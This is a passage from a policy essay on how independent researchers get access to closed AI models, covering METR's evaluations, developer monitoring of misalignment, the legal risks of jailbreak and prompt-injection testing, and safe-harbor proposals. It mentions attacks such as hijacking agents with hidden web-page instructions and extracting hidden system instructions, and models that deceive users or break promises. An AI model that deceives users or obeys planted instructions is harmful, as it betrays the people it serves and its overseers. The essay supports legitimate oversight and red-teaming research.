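| Choosing the question | High, if a public model can answer it | Medium: the developer selects proposals | Medium: both sides agree on the scope |
| Choosing the method | Medium: the usage policy applies | Medium: the usage policy and the budget apply | Medium: more methods are possible, but most need the developer's help |
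| Checking the data | High for her own transcripts, low for internal records | High for her own transcripts, low for internal records | Medium: sees internal records, but only those the developer provides |
| Interpreting the result | High | High | High in principle, though the developer may comment on drafts |
| Publishing it | High | High | Medium: the developer can remove confidential facts |
| Continuing afterward | Low: the developer can close the account or retire the model | Low: she also needs a new grant when the credits run out | Low: the developer can end the arrangement |

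Adding up the scores would be misleading, because different questions require different powers. Our student doesn't need Anthropic's internal records to find out whether Claude keeps its promises, but she would need them to find out whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Her freedom to publish is of little use on that question without the records.

### What a researcher loses with her access

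The threat of losing access matters less to someone who can replace what she loses. If OpenAI rejects our student's next application for credits, she loses at most $1,000 and can continue at her own expense. If it closes her account, she may not be able to buy access at all. An evaluator that loses access to a company's internal records can't buy them anywhere else.

If the student thinks a harsh paper would lower her chance of another $1,000 grant from 50% to 30%, her expected loss is $200, and few people would soften a paper for that. A nonprofit that has planned a year of work around one company's records has far more at stake, even if it thinks the company is very unlikely to retaliate. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic holds criticism against applicants. But Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason, so a researcher who suspected retaliation would have trouble proving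 it.

Researchers don't depend on the developer for continued access if they can download the model. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. It produced 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three are all about DeepSeek and Qwen models, and neither developer could have taken back a copy METR had downloaded. But METR can't learn how a company uses its models internally by testing a downloaded model.

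### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Social scientists have already tried a large collaboration of this kind, and an independent observer documented it. Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Some participants deactivated their accounts. Others saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. The researchers then looked for changes in participants' political attitudes and knowledge. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

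The 17 academics helped define the questions and design the studies, while Meta employees analyzed the raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* from CITAP, one participant's research center. Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no personal payment. The lead author was always an outside academic. Under the original rules, Meta's executives wouldn't learn the results until a few weeks before publication.

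The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He attended 350 online meetings and spent more than 500 hours watching the project. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but described the project as "independence by permission" and said it was not a model for future collaborations.

Hendrix interviewed Wagner about this judgment in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Wagner said the academics controlled the research design, the interpretation and the framing of the papers, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also wouldn't let them invent new features to test, so they could study whether a chronological feed made people less polarized but couldn't design and test a better feed.

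The academics had the least control over the data. They checked the code and could watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. One team asked for individual data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

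Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Wagner says in *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The first headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization. There was an innocent explanation for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyze than studies that combine several kinds of data, and the academics agreed to it. But a bigger paper on how information spreads on Facebook had to wait, although its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for tenure.

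The researchers said they had the final say over their papers' conclusions, according to *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. That is compatible with Wagner's view, because a researcher can decide what the data mean without deciding which data she gets. Meta went further in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta's own employees ran the analyses.

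The academics had some bargaining power. Meta wanted to publish a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, but it waited after the two lead academics objected strongly. Wagner thought some of the statement's claims went beyond what the papers showed. The academics could control their own conclusions but couldn't stop Meta from announcing different ones. Several of the academics were longtime critics of Meta, so the company evidently hadn't chosen only sympathetic researchers. But all the academics already had links to an earlier research partnership with it.

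#### The dispute over the feed

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a new problem. Around the election, Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm that reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds, and it made some of them while the feed experiment was running.

The experiment had found that people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the algorithm's feed. If the algorithm was unusually strict that fall, this result may not hold in ordinary times. Assigning people to the two feeds at random doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the comparison fair only for the weeks of the experiment.

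The dispute shows how much a study can depend on a setting that only the company controls. It doesn't prove that Meta deceived the academics, because Meta had publicly announced some of its election measures. Our student could have the same problem if a developer changed a hidden filter halfway through her 10,000 conversations. Her transcripts would be complete, but she might attribute the change in responses to the model or to her own prompts.

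### METR's relations with the companies

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. But companies give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens used to test the donor company's model mostly cover the cost of the test, while those used for METR's own engineering save it money, much as a donation would.

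METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that it relies on "strong working relationships" with companies, and that this reliance influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way.

Each company could leave any time before it approved the use of its nonpublic information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. An undisclosed departure could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose METR had found a serious problem at two of five companies, and one of those two had left. The report would have shown a problem at one company in four (25%) instead of two in five (40%).

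METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR didn't disclose each removal because it judged the details weren't important enough to its conclusions. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

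Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice. It would be a sign of bias only if METR kept equally weak claims that made a company look good. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, who might reasonably want to know which company monitors its models best. A company that does badly also has less reason to improve if nobody can see that its competitors do better.

METR stands by its conclusions and considers the project a large step forward. The companies could not approve or reject the report. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Letting companies leave silently may also have been necessary to get four competitors to share their best internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

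#### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. Gyges objects that free tokens are worth money, perhaps millions of dollars, and that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

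The argument about METR's funding is less direct. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program got its money from the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

These ties are good reasons for METR to disclose its conflicts, but they don't show that it has changed a finding to please anyone. Gyges gives the least weight to the objection that Anthropic can remove METR if it doesn't "play nice", but this is the most important objection for a researcher whose access the developer can end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because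 it dislikes their findings.

In October, Anthropic said that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial requirement by refusing payment. The operational requirement is harder to meet, because EconoTimes reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team with equipment and workspace. The team could hardly do this work from outside, since Anthropic's most sensitive records are on its own systems. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, the evaluators would presumably have to leave most of their evidence behind.

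### What one critical review can show

On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

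METR had agreed to this review under stricter terms, before it got employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, including an improvement in method, but none to their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report and didn't examine the underlying records.

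The review is good evidence that METR can criticize a company it depends on. METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

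But one published critical review is weak evidence of how often a developer would block one. Suppose a tolerant developer allows 95% of critical reviews and a less tolerant one allows 50%. If both types seem equally likely at first, one published review raises the probability that the developer is tolerant to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. A second raises it to 78%. These figures hold only if outsiders know how many critical reviews the evaluator submitted. If the developer might have blocked others in secret, the published ones are weaker evidence of tolerance.

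Blocking the review would also have been embarrassing for Anthropic if anyone had found out, because it had announced METR's new access only five days earlier and had presented it as a way to be publicly accountable. And although METR harshly criticized Anthropic's evidence, it agreed with the company's main conclusion. Like METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the review didn't test how a developer would respond to a warning that its models were too dangerous.

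METR had also acknowledged in May that its relations with companies affected some of its judgment calls, so a review that Anthropic left untouched could still reflect those relations. The severity of the published criticism suggests that METR didn't hold back much, but confirming this would require comparing the review with one by an equally expert team that saw the same report and didn't need Anthropic's future cooperation.

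### Employees outside the official channels

An evaluator may not be able to rely on worried employees to reveal what the company left out, because an employee who does so without permission can lose her job. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

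OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust". These accounts don't establish what the researchers shared, or whether OpenAI would have fired them if they hadn't criticized it. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for what she considers a good reason.

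Whoever is right, other employees now know what they risk by sending an outside group a document the company hasn't officially shared with it. Evaluators will therefore get most of their information from people the company has authorized to give it. If those people behave as former employees said Meta's researchers did, they will answer precise questions truthfully but volunteer little, so an evaluator who hasn't heard of an incident may not know to ask about it.

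## What could protect researchers while still preventing misuse?

A developer could promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith, and let someone outside the company settle disputes about who qualifies. It could still block dangerous answers and ban people who cause harm. Some companies have made parts of this promise, mostly to people who look for security flaws. US law doesn't require such a promise. In the European Union, developers that signed a voluntary code have promised something close to it, but only to evaluators they select.

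### Can a developer sue a researcher?

A researcher who breaks a developer's terms may lose her account, and the developer could also sue her for breach of contract. Two US federal laws might expose her to further claims.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could invoke it against someone who uses a model in an unintended way, though they add that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was improper. Our student has a valid account, so by the same reasoning she probably doesn't violate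 the CFAA by asking Claude a forbidden question. She would be in a weaker position if Anthropic banned her and she returned under another name.

Some violations of the CFAA are also crimes. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, but it's unclear how far this helps people who study AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A model that breaks its promises doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

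Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to stop digital piracy. It might apply to model testing because an AI service runs on software that is probably copyrighted, and the developer puts logins, rate limits and filters in front of it.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's use of prompts to research its model amounted to hacking, and used this allegation in its attempt to have the case dismissed. OpenAI was defending itself, so this is weak evidence about whether it would sue an academic.

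### What the Copyright Office decided

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. An advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included several of Longpre's co-authors wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research in general. The organizations behind copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the broader wording could cover disc players.

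In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended against the exemption. One of her main reasons was that she thought the methods researchers had described probably don't violate section 1201, so researchers don't need an exemption to use them. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

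| What the researcher does | Does it violate section 1201, in the Register's view? | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | No, if the login details are valid | Ban her again, or sue over the contract and perhaps under the CFAA |
| Slows a script to stay within a rate limit | No | Probably nothing, since OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this |
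| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not | Ban her, or sue over the contract |
| Fine-tunes a model so that it refuses less | Probably not | Ban her, or sue over the contract |
| Breaks into a login system | Possibly | Ban her and sue under several laws |

A technical measure generally counts under section 1201 only if people have to supply something, such as a password, to get access to the work. A rate limit only requires users to wait. To violate the law, a person must also avoid or disable the measure itself. Most district courts have held that someone who logs in with a valid password hasn't done this, even if she had no right to use the password.

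The Register applied the same test to guardrails. Developers filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and train the model to refuse. None of these works like a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through without a key. The model also seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. Researchers had found that customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training, which suggests that the training doesn't control access to anything.

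The Register's other main reason was that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problem. They struggle to study closed models because a company controls the service and can shut them out whatever copyright law says. A lawyer for the opponents likewise said at the hearing that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

Supporters of the exemption had some evidence that companies' controls limit research, but not that section 1201 does. In one study of jailbreaks, the researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They didn't say they would have bypassed the suspensions if the law had allowed it, and they didn't report any trouble testing GPT-4 and two other companies' chatbots. The Copyright Office found no sign that any AI service had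 used section 1201 to deter this kind of research, and worried that an exemption might wrongly suggest that everything outside it was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It thought that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions has bypassed a technical measure, because the developer trained the model not to reveal them. If NTIA is right, a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning might face a similar claim. Our student would have much less to worry about, since she only wants to test whether the model does what it promised to do.

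An analysis by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the outcome a partial win and says the Hacking Policy Council was pleased with the clarification. But the Register based her opinion on a thin record, and a court could disagree. Her reasoning may also fit some newer controls less well. Bypassing the hardware security key that OpenAI requires for its Daybreak program would be much closer to picking a lock than writing a clever prompt is.

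NTIA pointed out after the decision that the process couldn't take up new problems until 2027 at the earliest. That round has now begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a December 7, 2026 deadline for supporters' first comments on ten groups of proposals. The Register intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research and all but one of the other existing exemptions. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The security research exemption covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or has the owner's permission to test, so it hardly helps someone who tests a model on Anthropic's servers without permission.

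### What each side would promise

The legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would limit the developer's own power over researchers, which a copyright exemption can't do.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would treat good-faith testing as authorized under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201. It would waive any terms that forbid the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

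A developer can't waive criminal law, so it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. In some places it's a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain images, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on such cases and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

A researcher who has been promised she won't be sued can still lose her account partway through an experiment. Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. The developer would not restrict a project because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer independent and timely review of proposals, hear appeals openly, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

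In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had listed and report flaws promptly. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

That last condition could make our student worse off, since OpenAI currently lets her post her paper on the day she reports her results. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit before the company fixes it, but much less sense for a finding criminals can't use, such as that a model breaks its promises in 30% of conversations. A good safe harbor would limit the delay to findings that would help someone do harm.

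### Who decides what counts as good faith?

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic promised some protection to people who looked for security flaws, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes the promise weak when a researcher most needs it, because the company her paper embarrasses also judges her good faith.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to involve third parties. In the first, a university or nonprofit would approve a research project in advance, and the developer would then exempt the account from some of its usual enforcement. In the second, researchers could start work without approval, and independent reviewers would hear their appeals if the developer suspended them.

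Advance review would protect an experiment from interruption, which matters to someone running 10,000 conversations. But it takes time, and researchers can't always predict what they'll want to test next. Appeals let everyone start immediately and take reviewers' time only when there is a dispute, though a researcher may win her appeal after her credits have expired or the model is no longer available. A developer could reduce this problem by extending the credits for as long as the appeal lasts.

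Some companies may refuse to share control over these decisions. Longpre and colleagues would then settle for published criteria, a deadline for replies and an explanation of each decision. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide all three without giving up any control. These measures would have spared our student much of the guesswork over whether Claude's honesty counts as a guardrail.

### What if attackers pose as researchers?

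Longpre and colleagues say the safe harbor would protect people based on what they did, so attackers couldn't gain protection just by claiming to be researchers. Anyone who sold a jailbreak, or published it without reporting it, would have broken the rules and couldn't use the safe harbor. Reviewers would judge this after the fact, so an attacker couldn't get immunity in advance by filling out a form.

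This answer is good for the legal safe harbor, because a criminal who uses a stolen credit card isn't afraid of a lawsuit and gains little from a promise not to sue honest people. It's less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because an attacker benefits from every day his account stays open, even if reviewers later decide against him.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal a suspension, saying they were doing research, and 100 of them are attackers who are lying. Independent reviewers who catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly reject 5% of the honest researchers would restore 855 researchers' accounts and 10 attackers' accounts. The harm depends on what the 10 attackers can do with an account. If the developer's filters still apply to them, they gain about as much as they would from opening a new account with a different credit card. But 10 would be far too many if the developer had switched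 off its biological safeguards for them.

The developer should therefore keep the promise not to ban researchers separate from any decision to relax safeguards. A protected researcher could keep her account while the filters went on blocking answers about weapons. Developers could also require more checks for more dangerous work:

- Our student could pressure a model to break a promise without asking anyone, and appeal if the developer suspended her.
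- Someone who writes jailbreaks for a public model could register the account first and report any that work before publishing them. The developer could briefly pause the account if the prompts concerned weapons.
- Someone who needs a model without safeguards would still have to prove her identity and get approval, as she does now.

Registration makes audits less reliable, because the developer would know which accounts belonged to researchers and could treat them differently. A university could reduce this risk by registering a group of accounts in its own name and keeping the list of people who use them.

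These measures wouldn't stop every attacker, but the present rules don't either, because an attacker can return under a false name and ignore the terms. Researchers who could lose a university job are the most likely to obey a ban.

### What companies have promised so far

After reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor for security research in 2024 to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". These are unusually close to what our student does. But Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities OpenAI meant, and protection from a lawsuit wouldn't stop OpenAI from closing her account. OpenAI has since banned "unsolicited safety testing" in its usage policy, so she would be unwise to rely on the 2024 wording without asking OpenAI first.

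In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. That month, Anthropic updated its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for security researchers, which encourages good-faith reports of vulnerabilities in its systems. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do no more than is needed to prove it exists. Researchers may publish their findings but must coordinate the timing with the company. The policy fits someone who finds a way into other people's conversations, but a student who counts broken promises isn't looking for that kind of vulnerability, and she needs thousands of examples to measure how often promises are broken.

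#### HackerOne's framework

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop builds its chatbot on Claude, for example, the shop can't promise anything on Anthropic's behalf.

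The framework covers much of the work that ordinary security policies leave out, including tests of a model's behavior, its unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards. HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to standard practice in the field. The company can't withdraw the protection afterward. This is better than leaving the decision to the company's "sole discretion", but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about what standard practice is.

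HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, so a developer could display the badge on its HackerOne page while opening only its website to testing.

It's unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement mentions Anthropic only as a customer, and neither the announcement nor HackerOne's guide names any AI developer that has signed up. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. Researchers can check a company's HackerOne page for the badge before they start.

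HackerOne's published commitments also don't include keeping researchers' accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service would help a researcher argue that she hadn't broken any rule, but most of the framework is about lawsuits, and researchers are more likely to be suspended than sued.

#### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It pays for reports of ways to hijack an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page that make the agent reveal its user's private information. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time.

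The bounty also covers ways to evade a ban, as well as answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. In the second case, the company pays for reports of something its usage policy otherwise restricts, but a researcher who wanted to collect and study the leaked reasoning would still need permission.

The program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives the example of one that only makes a model rude. OpenAI does sometimes run private campaigns for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. Our student might persuade OpenAI that a model that deceives customers harms them, but it's hard to see what specific step would make the model more honest.

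The table shows how these four schemes apply to different kinds of research. All of them are voluntary.

| Study | OpenAI's 2024 safe harbor | Anthropic's disclosure policy | HackerOne's AI framework, if the developer adopts it | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model keeps its promises under pressure | Possibly, as academic safety research | Probably not | Yes, as research on model behavior | Only if it shows direct harm with a specific fix |
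| Jailbreaks that produce harmful answers | Possibly, as model vulnerability research | Probably not | Yes, as a way around safeguards | No, except in private campaigns |
| Hijacking an agent with hidden instructions | Possibly | Possibly, as a vulnerability | Yes | Yes, if it works at least half the time |
| Answers that reveal hidden reasoning | Possibly | Unclear | Probably, as unintended output | Yes |
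| Flaws that expose other users' data | Yes, as security research | Yes | Under HackerOne's separate security safe harbor | Usually goes to OpenAI's security bounty |

The bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw, but OpenAI's announcement includes no promise to protect them from lawsuits or suspensions while they look for one.

### Could someone else hand out access?

At the University of Toronto, a committee awards the Claude credits, so applicants have less reason to please Anthropic. The committee can pay for our student's experiment, but it can't permit it, and Anthropic can still suspend researchers who receive the credits.

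Longpre and colleagues proposed giving outside bodies more power than that. They suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. AI developers were already donating credits through it in early 2024. NAIRR would help choose a network of universities and nonprofits, each of which would authorize its own researchers. The developer would issue each organization its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account, so that it could trace any misuse to the organization responsible.

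This is still a proposal. NAIRR's credits and the Toronto award show that developers will let someone else allocate their money, but in both cases the developers keep the power to enforce the rules.

The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for social media researchers who want access to Meta's user data. A similar intermediary for access to AI models wouldn't need to hold anything sensitive. It would mainly have to read proposals, check who the applicants were and respond when something went wrong.

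The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a developer could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this, so they want NAIRR to help select the partners. Second, an organization responsible for its members' misuse may become more cautious than the developer. A university lawyer worried about one researcher's jailbreaks could reject the same projects that OpenAI would have rejected. The university would need a limit on its liability, which OpenAI's biology program doesn't offer.

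Review boards could help with decisions that one university shouldn't make alone. In 2022, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed an independent board to judge requests for deeper access to models. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API, with independent reviewers deciding who could use it. Such a board could, for example, let a researcher see a model's hidden reasoning or use a version from before safety training.

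Sending ordinary studies to a board would make little sense. A board that received 2,000 applications a month and spent half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff. If it handled only appeals and requests for special access, a much smaller group could do the work and give reasons for its decisions.

### What does the law require?

#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing" to the authorities, according to the text agreed in early 2024, which Longpre and colleagues quote. Because the testing can be purely internal, a developer could comply without giving any academics access.

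Developers that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to do more and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable public models, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings.

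In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, under which the developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would make a serious danger worse.

This gives the people it covers the equivalent of both safe harbors Longpre and colleagues proposed. It also gives the developer much less power over publication than OpenAI reserved in its 2025 pre-release testing contracts. But the developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes itself, and an "adequate" number could be very few. The access is for studying large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers don't have to offer it for a model that is about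 as safe as one they have already assessed.

The student could apply as an evaluator and argue that a model that misleads people when instructed to might also manipulate them on a large scale. A developer could reasonably answer that her vacuum cleaner salesman isn't a danger on that scale. If the developer rejected her application, the code's promise against retaliation wouldn't cover her ordinary account.

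The Digital Services Act, which is also in force, gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to the EU. This right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Until it does, researchers can't use this right to get data from ChatGPT. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the same Act, but the report doesn't give academics access to Claude's data.

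Even a designation might not help our student much. She could ask for data on how the search feature affects people, which she couldn't get through an API account. But she would get no new right to pressure a model through the API, and OpenAI's usage policy would still apply to her experiment. The Act would be more useful to someone who wanted to know how often ChatGPT misleads real users.

#### The United States

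The United States has no comparable federal right of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require a developer to admit any particular researcher, and it doesn't protect an academic whose account the developer closes.

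In December 2026, Congress was considering bills on the most advanced AI but had passed none, so researchers can't yet rely on them. A law that let government officials test models wouldn't necessarily help academics. To protect our student, a law would have to limit when a developer can suspend or sue someone for good-faith research, and specify who decides whether she qualifies for that protection.
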